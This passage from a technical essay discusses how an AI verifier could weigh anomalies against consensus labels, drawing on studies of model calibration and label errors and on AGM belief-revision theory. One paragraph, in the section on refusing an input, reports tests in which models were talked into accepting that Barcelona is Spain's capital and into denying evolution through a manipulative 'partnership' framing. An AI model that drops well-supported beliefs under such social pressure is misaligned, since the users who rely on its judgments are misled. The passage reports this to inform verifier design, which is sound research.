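| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 91% | 10% |

Further runs on the same instrument would never raise the probability above 10%, but one anomalous result from a second instrument would raise it to 53%.

Physicists met this problem in September 2011, when the OPERA team reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached a detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The measurement covered more than 15,000 neutrinos, and the chance of a statistical fluke was less than one in a hundred million. In November the team repeated the test with shorter pulses, and 20 more neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The repeat ruled out an error in how the team had modelled the pulses, but it used the same timing system, which turned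 out to have a loose fibre-optic cable. In March 2012 another detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no sign that they had travelled faster than light.

A result can be very unlikely to be a statistical fluke and still be wrong, because the probability of a fluke doesn't account for equipment faults such as a loose cable. A verifier should therefore check what each result depends on, including instruments, data, software and materials, and avoid treating results that share a dependency as fully independent evidence.

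### How well language models weigh evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this kind of weighing in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, they showed the models up to 16 results from related experiments and had them estimate the probability that it was true. The researchers then compared a model's odds before and after each result to work out how strong it had judged that evidence to be.

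Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But neither model's probabilities were significantly more accurate than always answering 50%, as measured by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The models tended to state probabilities that were too low, yet they also reacted too strongly to individual results, and the order of the evidence affected their conclusions. Overreaction compounds when there are several anomalies. If a claim starts with a 1% chance of being false, and each of three anomalies is three times likelier when the claim is false, that chance should rise to 21%. A verifier that treats each anomaly as ten times likelier will reach 91%.

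Igoe and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the outcomes to minimise its squared error, and it gave much more reliable probabilities. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities were still on about the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. A developer could avoid the order effects by having a model estimate only how much likelier each result is under one hypothesis than the other, then using ordinary software to multiply the odds by those ratios. The answer would still depend on the model's estimates and on whether it had correctly identified which results shared a source.

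### Confident disagreement with a label

A verifier also needs ways to find anomalies that nobody has pointed out, such as looking for labels that a model contradicts with high confidence. Nahum and colleagues tried this on four datasets in which each label records whether one text is factually consistent with another. They averaged the answers of four language models, each given four different prompts, and compared the averages with the original labels on 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the average and the label conflicted, without seeing either, and discussed any they disagreed on.

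| Type of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels found to be wrong | Disputes in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Across all four datasets, the label was wrong in about 46% of the disputes, and in over two thirds of those where the models were more than 95% confident. These are very good results for a flag, but the datasets contained many errors. In a field with few errors, a smaller share of flags would be right.

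The researchers also used the flags to clean training data. Reversing the labels that the models' predictions most confidently contradicted worked better than deleting them, and models trained on cleaned data performed up to 4% better. Nahum and colleagues think reversal worked well partly because so many of the original labels were wrong.

Their method can't find errors that the models share with the labels, because the researchers counted a label as correct, without rechecking it, whenever the models agreed with it. This limitation matters more for a verifier trained on the labels it checks. The researchers did not train the flagging models on these datasets. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that was trained on examples from them, ranked second of nine against the original labels but eighth against the corrected ones, probably because it had learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

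With stronger models, a dispute can be much better evidence that the answer key is wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In three benchmarks drawn from published exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. But in many of the other cases, the reference answer was correct and the grading was wrong. One automatic grader gave no marks for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A verifier's developer should rule out such grading errors before treating a dispute as evidence against the consensus.

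### Surprise at a new finding

Another possible signal is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity is high when the words in the text tend to have low probabilities. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the model giving each word in the text a probability of one in ten.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured language models' perplexity on more than two million abstracts of papers published after the models' training data ended. Reviewers of high-perplexity conference papers were less sure of their judgments and used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers appeared disproportionately in both the most and the least prestigious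 journals, and those in the most prestigious journals received fewer citations at first. In the arts and humanities, by contrast, high-perplexity papers were less likely to appear in the top journals and more likely to appear in the bottom ones.

Surprise does not indicate whether a finding is right. One model's mean perplexity was 9.15 for ordinary research articles, between 11.02 and 12.25 for each of three groups of celebrated papers, including *Physics World*'s breakthroughs of 2024, and 12.09 for 327 retracted articles. Polywater and quasicrystals would presumably both have scored high.

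Perplexity can also miss the conflicts that a verifier most needs to notice. "Bacteria cause stomach ulcers" contradicted the medical consensus in 1980, but its wording was ordinary. Rare jargon may also raise an abstract's perplexity even when the abstract contradicts nothing. Zhang and Evans found that replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only a little, so perplexity measures more than vocabulary. However, it still applies to the whole abstract and doesn't isolate a conflict with a particular claim. A developer could get a more precise signal by asking the verifier to predict an experiment's result before showing it the actual result.

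### What an independent check changes

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A specialist would typically need about a day to solve one. The contributors had worked out solutions to their own problems, and the answers were hard to guess and usually numerical. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems.

Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several other answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found that the specialists had made subtle errors and Astra was right every time. A verifier that had learned to reproduce the original answer key would have marked all of these answers wrong. The specialists could settle the disputes by rechecking their calculations, so they did not have to decide whose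 judgment to trust.

The checks were not perfectly independent, because some specialists had used AI tools on their solutions, so a solution and an agent's answer could share an error. The account of the corrections covers only answers that differed from the key, so an error that Astra shared with a specialist could have gone unnoticed. This is less likely with unusual numbers than with true-or-false answers.

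A check can matter even more when it contradicts what nearly all experts believe. People learn at school to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, and around 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Anatoly Karatsuba, who was 23, soon found a method that did. Scientific American uses 12 × 34 as an example. The school method needs four small multiplications: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's needs only three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 gives 10, the sum of the two products he skipped. The answer is then 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408. Repeating this trick saves a lot of work when the numbers are very long.

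Later methods were faster still. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* gave an algorithm that multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps, as two mathematicians had conjectured in 1971. Most experts thought no algorithm could be faster. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number. The saving is far too small to be useful, but it contradicts that belief.

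The algorithm was one of 372 results that OpenAI released that day. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but that hardly any human had yet understood any of the proofs. The release did not show that experts are usually wrong. It included a proof that L = BPL, a statement about computing with very little memory that nobody had seriously doubted. It also answered a question that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most people expected. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that it was 2.

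David Harvey, co-author of the previous record, was one of the people best placed to judge the multiplication algorithm. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) says that he gave up on reading the paper and had Claude Fable 5.1 explain it to him. After two weeks of hard work, he understood a small part of the argument and considered the result plausible. As far as he knew, no Lean proof of the result existed on 20 October. He wrote that such a proof would greatly increase his confidence, provided that a Lean expert had checked the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

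Harvey also expected that thousands of AI instances had examined the argument and found it correct, since otherwise people would have heard. Those instances provide much weaker evidence than thousands of independent referees would, because many are copies of the same few models and could miss the same gap. The lack of a reported error is still some evidence that the argument is correct, because a single instance that found a real gap could have pointed to the faulty step, and a mathematician could have checked it.

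A Lean proof would be far stronger evidence than a long, unchecked proof. Suppose a verifier gives a 1% chance that a method faster than n log n exists. If a long, unchecked proof is ten times more likely to appear when such a method exists, it raises the probability to 9%. If a Lean proof with a correctly stated theorem is 100,000 times more likely to appear when the method exists, it raises the probability from 1% to 99.9%, as much as five independent unchecked proofs would. The verifier would then have no reason to wait for most experts to change their minds.

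The main remaining risk is that the computer has checked a different theorem from the one people think it has checked, which is why Harvey wanted an expert to read the statement. Outsiders can also repeat the check. In November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs about n√(log n) operations in the standard model, where the usual method takes about n log n. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider has already rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof.

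### Fields with no quick check

Most claims a verifier scores are not backed by anything like a Lean proof. No calculation could have settled whether the continents move, for example. Chandra and colleagues point out that even in theoretical physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after someone has proposed a theory and chosen a question to answer with it.

In biology, the answer treated as correct is often itself an experimental result. In one part of Igoe and colleagues' test, a hypothesis counted as true if the drug's measured effect on the gene exceeded a set size and was statistically significant. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but the measurement can be wrong. If a model disagrees with the measurement, the model may be right, and it takes more experiments to find out.

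Randomised trials give medicine a better check, but they can take years. By the 1990s, dozens of studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. In 2002, a trial with more than 16,000 women found slightly more heart disease among those given oestrogen and progestin than among those given a placebo. One likely reason is that women who chose hormones were already healthier and better off, so the earlier studies shared an error, as OPERA's two measurements did. (The trial's participants were also older than most women who start hormones, and researchers still debate how much of the difference age explains.) A verifier that counted each study as independent evidence would have rated the benefit almost certain.

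Where no quick check exists, a verifier should usually leave a serious anomaly unresolved. It can lower its confidence in the accepted claim as far as the odds justify, keep the anomaly on file, and state what kind of result would settle the question. It may also be able to suggest the next experiment. When Igoe and colleagues let models choose experiments one at a time, their trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. For the hormone studies, the most informative next step would have been a randomized trial, because another survey of women who had chosen the treatment themselves would probably have repeated the error.

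## Deciding which accepted claims give way: AGM postulates and entrenchment

Once a verifier has accepted an anomaly, it must decide which of its other claims to give up. Suppose it accepts three claims: no bacteria live in the stomach; if none live there, an uncontaminated stomach biopsy will grow none; and a particular stomach biopsy was uncontaminated. If it then accepts that this biopsy grew bacteria, it must give up at least one of the three, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

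Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the standard theory of such choices, called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Two of the three had earlier studied changes in legal codes, which raise a similar problem because a parliament that wants to abolish a rule may also have to repeal other rules that together imply it.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

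AGM uses a belief set, K, to represent what a reasoner accepts. K includes everything that follows logically from its members, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. K can change in three ways in response to an input sentence p.

Expansion adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and whatever else is needed so that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent. Only expansion has a single possible result. For example, a verifier that contracts by "this biopsy grew no bacteria" could do so by dropping any one of three claims.

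The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". To accept that the biopsy grew bacteria, the verifier first stops accepting that it grew none, then adds the new result. The difficult choices all occur in the first step, the contraction. The Harper identity defines contraction in terms of revision: K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p). The claims that remain after p is removed are those in both the original set and the set revised by ¬p.

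### The eight postulates for revision

AGM sets out postulates that any rational method of revision should satisfy, but it doesn't prescribe a single method. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is included in".

| Postulate | In symbols | What a verifier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | Accept everything that follows from the claims it accepts |
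| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | Accept the new claim |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Accept nothing beyond its old claims, the new one and their consequences |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K ∗ p | Give up nothing when the new claim contradicts nothing it accepts |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, K ∗ p is consistent | Avoid contradictions, unless the new claim contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Respond the same way however someone words the claim |
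| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | On learning p and q together, accept nothing that revising by p and then adding q would not have given it |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | Lose nothing from that result, provided q is compatible with the set revised by p |

The last two postulates cover revising for two claims together, such as a report that a biopsy grew bacteria and that they were curved. If the set revised for the growth does not rule out curved bacteria, revising for the whole report should give the same result as revising for the growth and then adding the shape.

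Some of these requirements are hard for a language model to meet. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) cites tests in which researchers reworded or translated questions. Modern models answered fairly consistently on simple facts but less so on controversial topics, where a verifier is most likely to need revision. A developer can test for Extensionality by submitting the same anomaly in several wordings and comparing which claims the verifier gives up.

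The postulates also permit some absurd behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) describes a method that satisfies the AGM postulates but keeps every accepted claim only when the new input conflicts with none of them. Otherwise, it keeps just the input and its consequences. A verifier using this method could respond to one biopsy result that contradicts an accepted claim by giving up all it had accepted about astronomy and geography. The logician Rohit Parikh proposed an extra condition in 1999 that protects claims on unrelated subjects, but the verifier still needs a way to choose which claims to give up within a subject.

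AGM revision also assumes that the world has stayed the same and only the information has changed. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains that the revised set describes how things were before the information arrived. Suppose a verifier accepts that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If it learns that the table holds a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. It should not conclude this if it learns that someone has just put a book there, because a magazine may already have been there. Attaching a time to each claim lets the verifier treat these cases differently, which is another reason to keep dates with labels.

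### Refusing an input

Success is the most disputed postulate because it would give control over a verifier to anyone who could supply its inputs. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, some models agreed within relatively few turns that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The researchers also pressed a model to deny evolution without discussing biology. They first got it to agree that it was their partner and that partners need shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. The tests included older models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer ones may resist longer, but a verifier that followed Success would accept such claims immediately. Success ignores the distinction *BeliefShift* (2026) draws between revision, which is caused by external evidence, and sycophantic drift, which comes from the model's own bias without new information.

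A defender of AGM can reply that somebody should check the input before revision begins. A developer can also word the input more cautiously, as "a laboratory reported growth from this biopsy" instead of "bacteria live in the stomach". The verifier can then weigh its claim that the laboratory is reliable against its claim about the stomach. This is good practice, but the problem remains because the report itself may be forged.

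Other logicians have given up Success. In credibility-limited revision, the developer specifies a set C of credible sentences. The verifier revises as usual if p is in C and otherwise leaves K unchanged. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes a version in which the reasoner ignores any input that would destabilise its beliefs, giving up Success to preserve Consistency. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves that no operator of this kind exists if the starting beliefs may be inconsistent. Consensus labels from many people will often contradict each other, so a developer would have to resolve the contradictions before using this method.

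David Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs instead. The verifier accepts an input only if it is consistent with the core, and may then give up any belief outside the core. This would stop a user from persuading the verifier that Madrid is not the capital of Spain. But if the developer chose the core by counting votes, the core in 1980 would have included the claim that the stomach is sterile, and the verifier would have rejected any biopsy result that contradicted it.

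Both methods make the verifier either accept an input or ignore it, although doubt is often the right response. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a method with a third option:

- if p is highly credible, the result is K ∗ p;
- if p has some credibility, the result is K ∩ (K ∗ p);
- if p has none, the result is K.

By the Harper identity, the second result is K ÷ ¬p. The verifier gives up its claim that p is false without accepting that p is true. If p is "bacteria live in the stomach", an anonymous post would change nothing, a few cultures from one laboratory might lead the verifier to suspend judgment, and repeated findings from several laboratories could lead it to accept the claim. The second result also avoids a problem with Vacuity, which would oblige a verifier to accept any claim it had no reason to reject, because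 K stays the same when p has only some credibility and contradicts nothing in K.

A verifier can also accept only part of an input. In selective revision, K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p), where f(p) is normally a consequence of p that leaves out the less credible part. For example, a verifier given a report that bacteria live in the stomach and cause ulcers could accept only that they live there.

Two-level revision with partial acceptance seems the best fit for a verifier, if the verifier also records the inputs it ignores. The developer still has to decide which inputs belong at each level. A fixed probability threshold could settle this, but it conflicts with a condition that Garapa and colleagues discuss, under which a reasoner that would accept "A or B" as an input must also be willing to accept A or to accept B. Suppose two incubators each have a 48% chance of being the only faulty one. A verifier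 with a 95% threshold would accept a report that one of them is faulty, at 96%, but would not accept a report that named a particular one. That is sensible, so here it seems better to drop the condition than the threshold.

### Recovery, closure and lost sources

Contraction has its own postulates, and the most debated is Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If a reasoner gives up p and later accepts it again, every belief lost by giving up p must come back.

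The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then stops believing she had any children when a friend points out that the book is a novel. Later a reliable source confirms that she had a child. The reader should now believe only that, but Recovery also brings back the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter. The original belief set contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from her having a son. AGM contraction keeps this conditional because it doesn't imply that she had a child, so when the reader learns that she did, the belief that she had a son returns.

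Recovery does no harm when a verifier replaces p with its negation. Once the verifier accepts that Cleopatra had no children, "if she had a child, she had a son" is trivially true whether or not the contraction kept it. Recovery can cause errors when a verifier suspends judgment on p, as it often should, and later accepts p again. A claim from a retracted paper could then return because another source confirmed something much weaker.

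Closure causes different problems. Every belief set contains infinitely many sentences, including ones nobody would bother to store, such as "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote Hamlet". Levi's answer was that a belief set contains what a reasoner is committed to, whether or not the reasoner has worked it out. That makes sense as an ideal, but *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case. The computing time of known methods can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Closure also lets a single contradiction spread to the whole belief set, since in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. If two of a verifier's million labels contradicted each other, its belief set would contain every sentence and its negation, and nothing in the set would show which two labels were responsible.

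A belief set also doesn't record where its claims came from. Suppose two verifiers both accept that no bacteria live in the stomach and that ulcers are not infections. The first has separate evidence for each claim. The second has evidence only that the stomach is sterile, and infers the claim about ulcers from that. Their belief sets can be identical, but if the stomach turns out to contain bacteria, only the first verifier still has a reason to keep its claim about ulcers.

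A belief base, the set of sentences a reasoner holds independently, preserves this difference because derived claims last only as long as the sentences that support them. The first verifier's base contains both claims. The second's contains "no bacteria live in the stomach" and "if none live there, ulcers are not infections", so if it gives up the first sentence, it also loses the claim about ulcers. Belief bases also handle the Cleopatra example correctly. The claims that she had a son and that she had a daughter are separate entries. The reasoner drops both on learning that their source is a novel, and a later report that she had a child restores neither.

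One way to contract a base by p is kernel contraction, which finds every minimal set of sentences that implies p and removes at least one sentence from each. A base can also contain a contradiction without containing every sentence, so the verifier can add an input first, find the conflict, and then decide whether to remove the input or an older claim. Logicians call this semi-revision, and it gives the verifier another way to refuse an input.

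Computer scientists were working on similar problems before AGM. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when its reasons fail. *PACMI* (2026) applies the idea to the memory of AI agents, storing memories in ordinary language and using a language model to judge, within fixed rules, how new evidence bears on them. This makes the method practical for text, but a claim could remain after its only support was withdrawn if the model missed the connection.

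Revising an explicit base of claims is probably safer than trying to correct claims inside the model. *BeliefShift* cites an argument by Hase and colleagues that current methods of editing a model lack the consistency (changing related claims) and locality (leaving unrelated ones alone) that trustworthy revision needs. In a base, a developer can at least see which entries changed.

Which claims survive a revision depends on how the developer divides them up. If a base stores "the stomach is sterile and excess acid causes ulcers" as one sentence, giving up the sterile stomach also removes the acid theory, which could stay if the two were stored separately. A developer should therefore break claims into small parts before any conflict arises.

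### Ranking claims by entrenchment

Even with a good base, a verifier needs a ranking of which claims to give up first. *Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2014) gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and who thinks forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that rain is forecast for both days. If she is surer of forecasts than of a sunny Wednesday, she gives up the sunny Wednesday. With the opposite ranking, she would give up her belief that forecasts are never wrong. She can keep her belief about Tuesday in both cases, because it fits the forecast.

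This kind of ranking is called an entrenchment ordering. p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is strictly less entrenched. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson set five conditions for such an ordering. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991) explain the reasoning behind most of them in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*.

1. Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
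2. Dominance: if q follows from p, then p ≤ q. A reasoner can't give up q and keep p, so it should be at least as willing to give up p.
3. Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). To give up "p and q", a reasoner need only give up one of them. Together with Dominance, this makes "p and q" exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two.
4. Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those that rank lowest.
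5. Maximality: only logical truths rank highest.

Maximality ranks every factual claim below the truths of logic. This suits a verifier because it leaves every factual claim open to revision, however firmly people hold it.

In contraction, q survives the removal of p if q was in K and p < (p ∨ q), where ∨ means "or". (If p is a logical truth, nothing changes.) The rule uses "p or q" because that sentence is false only if p and q are both false. If it is more entrenched than p, then losing both p and q would be harder to accept than losing p alone, so the reasoner can give up p and keep q.

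A simpler rule would keep q whenever p < q. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied this rule in 2000 and called it severe withdrawal. It avoids Recovery, but it removes too much. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up the more entrenched belief means giving up the other as well, although the two are unrelated.

The first three conditions imply that any two sentences are comparable, which is a demanding requirement. Few people could say whether they are more certain of a fossil's age or a drug's effect. Lindström and Rabinowicz allow some claims to be incomparable, so there can be several equally reasonable revisions. They also reject Recovery, which contraction by the "p or q" rule always satisfies.

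### The biopsy that grew bacteria

In the ulcer case, the verifier has to remove the sentence "this biopsy grew no bacteria". That sentence follows from the three accepted claims together but not from any two of them, so the verifier must give up at least one of the three. A fourth accepted claim, that excess acid causes ulcers, is not involved in the conflict.

To apply the rule, the verifier needs ranks for combined sentences as well as single claims. One simple method assigns each basic claim a penalty for being false and adds the penalties when several are false. A sentence's rank is the lowest total penalty among the cases in which it is false. These ranks satisfy all five conditions. For instance, "p and q" is false if either claim is false, so it ranks as high as the lower-ranked of the two, as Conjunctiveness requires.

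The table uses invented penalties for two rankings. Each total is the lowest penalty among all situations in which the biopsy grew bacteria and the claim in that row is false.

| Accepted claim | Cost by votes | Total by votes | Cost by support | Total by support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This biopsy was clean | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No bacteria live in the stomach | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| If none live there, a clean biopsy grows none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
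| Excess acid causes ulcers | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Under both rankings, the smallest penalty for accounting for the growth is 1, so a claim survives if its total is more than 1. When votes set the penalties, the verifier gives up only the claim that the biopsy was clean. It then adds the growth, and the remaining claims imply that someone contaminated the sample. It would reach the same conclusion about each later biopsy if it applied the same ranking afresh.

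Ranking by independent support might also lead the verifier to reject the claim that the first biopsy was clean, since one technician's assurance is weak evidence. Suppose the laboratory then repeats its controls. Blank plates handled in the same way grow nothing, newly sterilised instruments make no difference, and a second laboratory grows the same bacteria from its own samples. Contamination is now a much less plausible explanation. Thousands of people believed the stomach was sterile, but much of the support for that claim came from a single 1954 study, whose stain showed these bacteria poorly. Using the values in the last two columns, the verifier gives up the claim that no bacteria live in the stomach. It then adds the observed growth and concludes that bacteria do live there.

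The acid theory survives under both rankings. Accounting for the growth already carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting the acid theory as well would add that theory's own penalty. This is the right result, because bacteria could live in the stomach without causing ulcers. A verifier that abandoned the acid theory at this point would have gone beyond its evidence, even though its conclusion would have turned out to be right.

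The treatment trials change this. Suppose the verifier also accepts that the 1988 trial was fair, and that clearing the bacteria will not prevent relapses if acid alone causes ulcers. The trial found far fewer relapses among patients whose treatment had cleared the bacteria. The claim that acid alone causes ulcers is now part of the conflict, and the verifier should give it up if the trial has better support. The verifier can keep the weaker claim that acid contributes to ulcers, because there is separate evidence that drugs that suppress acid heal them.

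If the developer can't rank the claim that the biopsy was clean against the claim that the stomach is sterile, Lindström and Rabinowicz's approach gives two acceptable revisions, one in which someone contaminated the sample and one in which bacteria live in the stomach. The verifier can accept what both share, including the growth and the acid theory, and report that one of the two explanations must be right. That would have been a good answer before the controls.

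### Why probabilities can't serve as the ranking

The probabilities that most verifiers already give to claims can't serve as the entrenchment ordering, because they don't satisfy Conjunctiveness. This postulate requires "p and q" to rank as high as the weaker of the two claims. But if two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The gap grows with the number of claims. A hundred independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, have only a 37% chance of all being true.

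An entrenchment ordering ranks a conjunction only by its weakest part, whereas probability takes account of every way the conjunction could fail. Touazi, Cayrol and Dubois trace the weakest-part rule to Theophrastus, a student of Aristotle, who held that a chain of reasoning is as valid as its weakest link.

Accepting every claim above a probability threshold doesn't solve the problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the threshold is 0.95 and two claims each have a probability of 0.96, but the probability that both are true is 0.94. A verifier would accept each claim but not their conjunction, which breaks Closure. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a more complicated test that preserves Closure by requiring each possibility the reasoner leaves open to be more probable than all the excluded possibilities combined. But if one possibility has a probability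 of 0.51 and 49 others have 0.01 each, this test allows the reasoner to accept the first outright, which would be reckless for a verifier.

This conflict affects any verifier that covers a large body of claims. If it accepts a million claims one at a time and reasonably estimates that 2% of them are false, Closure requires it to accept also that all million are true, which contradicts its estimate. Makinson described the same difficulty in 1965 for an author who believes every statement in their book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

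A verifier can keep both probabilities and entrenchment ranks, showing users the probabilities and using the ranks to repair conflicts. To rank each basic claim, it can take the base-10 logarithm of the claim's odds as the penalty for rejecting it. A claim at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which gives a penalty of about 0.95. A conjunction of two such claims is false if either one is, so its rank is also about 0.95, as Conjunctiveness requires. Adding these penalties assumes that the claims could fail independently. If two claims rest on the same study, the verifier should treat the study's reliability as a separate claim, so that it counts the penalty for the study being wrong only once.

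### Where the ranking should come from

AGM describes what follows from a ranking of claims but not how to produce the ranking. Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers limited guidance on acquiring preferences from users, data or experts. A developer could rank claims by votes, explanatory role, age or evidence.

Votes are the easiest basis for ranking claims to collect, but also the least suitable. Thousands of doctors can have an opinion on whether bacteria live in the stomach, but only a few people know whether one biopsy was clean. Ranking claims by how many people accept them will therefore nearly always favour general beliefs over particular observations, so an anomalous observation will rarely overturn a general belief. Ranking by the percentage of informed voters who accept a claim would be fairer, but the percentage for the observation might come from three voters and the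 percentage for the general belief from thousands, many of whom learned it from the same textbook.

Gärdenfors's original proposal was to rank claims by explanatory power and general usefulness, so that a reasoner would usually keep a law of nature and give up a single factual claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* describes a related idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared beliefs to a web. Beliefs at the edge can change with little effect, while a change near the centre requires many other adjustments. A verifier that ranked claims this way would have been right to keep relativity after the 2011 report of faster-than-light neutrinos, since the measurement later turned out to be wrong. But false claims can also be central, as in 1543, when the belief that the Earth stood still helped to explain why stones fall and why the stars seem to turn overhead. Revising a central claim takes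 more work, which is a reason to check carefully first, but a claim's explanatory role is only weak evidence that it is true.

A claim's age is informative only if people have spent that time testing it. A belief that has survived a century of attempts to refute it deserves a high entrenchment rank. But crystallographers believed for generations that every ordered solid has a repeating structure, and hardly anyone had checked. If a verifier already counts the tests a claim has passed, the claim's age adds little.

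Independent evidence is the best main source for ranking claims by entrenchment. The heart recommendations that Neuman and colleagues tracked were more likely to last when several randomised trials supported them than when only expert opinion did, so a verifier that ranked them by evidence would have given up the weaker ones first. Votes can still count as evidence when the voters have examined different data. The drawback is the work of tracing each claim to its sources and checking which sources overlap. A manipulator could also publish several reports that look independent but come from one source.

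A reasonable policy would rank claims by independent support and use explanatory role to break near-ties. If neither gives a clear answer, the verifier should treat the claims as incomparable and report the possible revisions. The developer should choose the ranking method before an anomaly arrives. Otherwise, anyone who wants to protect the consensus can raise the threatened claim's rank afterwards and attribute the anomaly to a faulty biopsy.

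## Whether repeated revisions reach the truth

A ranking of claims lets a verifier revise once, but a verifier used for years may revise thousands of times, and some of the inputs it accepts will be false. The AGM postulates put few limits on a series of revisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory has no explicit representation of time. Its revision operation takes a belief set and an input and returns a new belief set, but no new ranking for the next revision. A verifier could therefore switch to an unrelated ranking after every revision and still satisfy all eight postulates each time.

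A postulate that seems harmless for a single revision can also look doubtful over a series of revisions. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin describes someone who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. When she learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, she gives up her beliefs about both, since either could be wrong. She then learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This contradicts nothing she still believes, so the Vacuity postulate requires her to keep believing that Satie is French, and she must conclude that all three are French. Lin suggests that she might reasonably give up her belief about Satie instead.

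A probability calculation gives Vacuity some support. Suppose each composer is either French or Italian, and each of her first beliefs had an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that only the belief about Verdi was wrong is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the chance that only the other two were wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Satie is therefore still 90% likely to be French. But she can work this out only if she remembers how well supported her original beliefs were, and a belief set doesn't record that.

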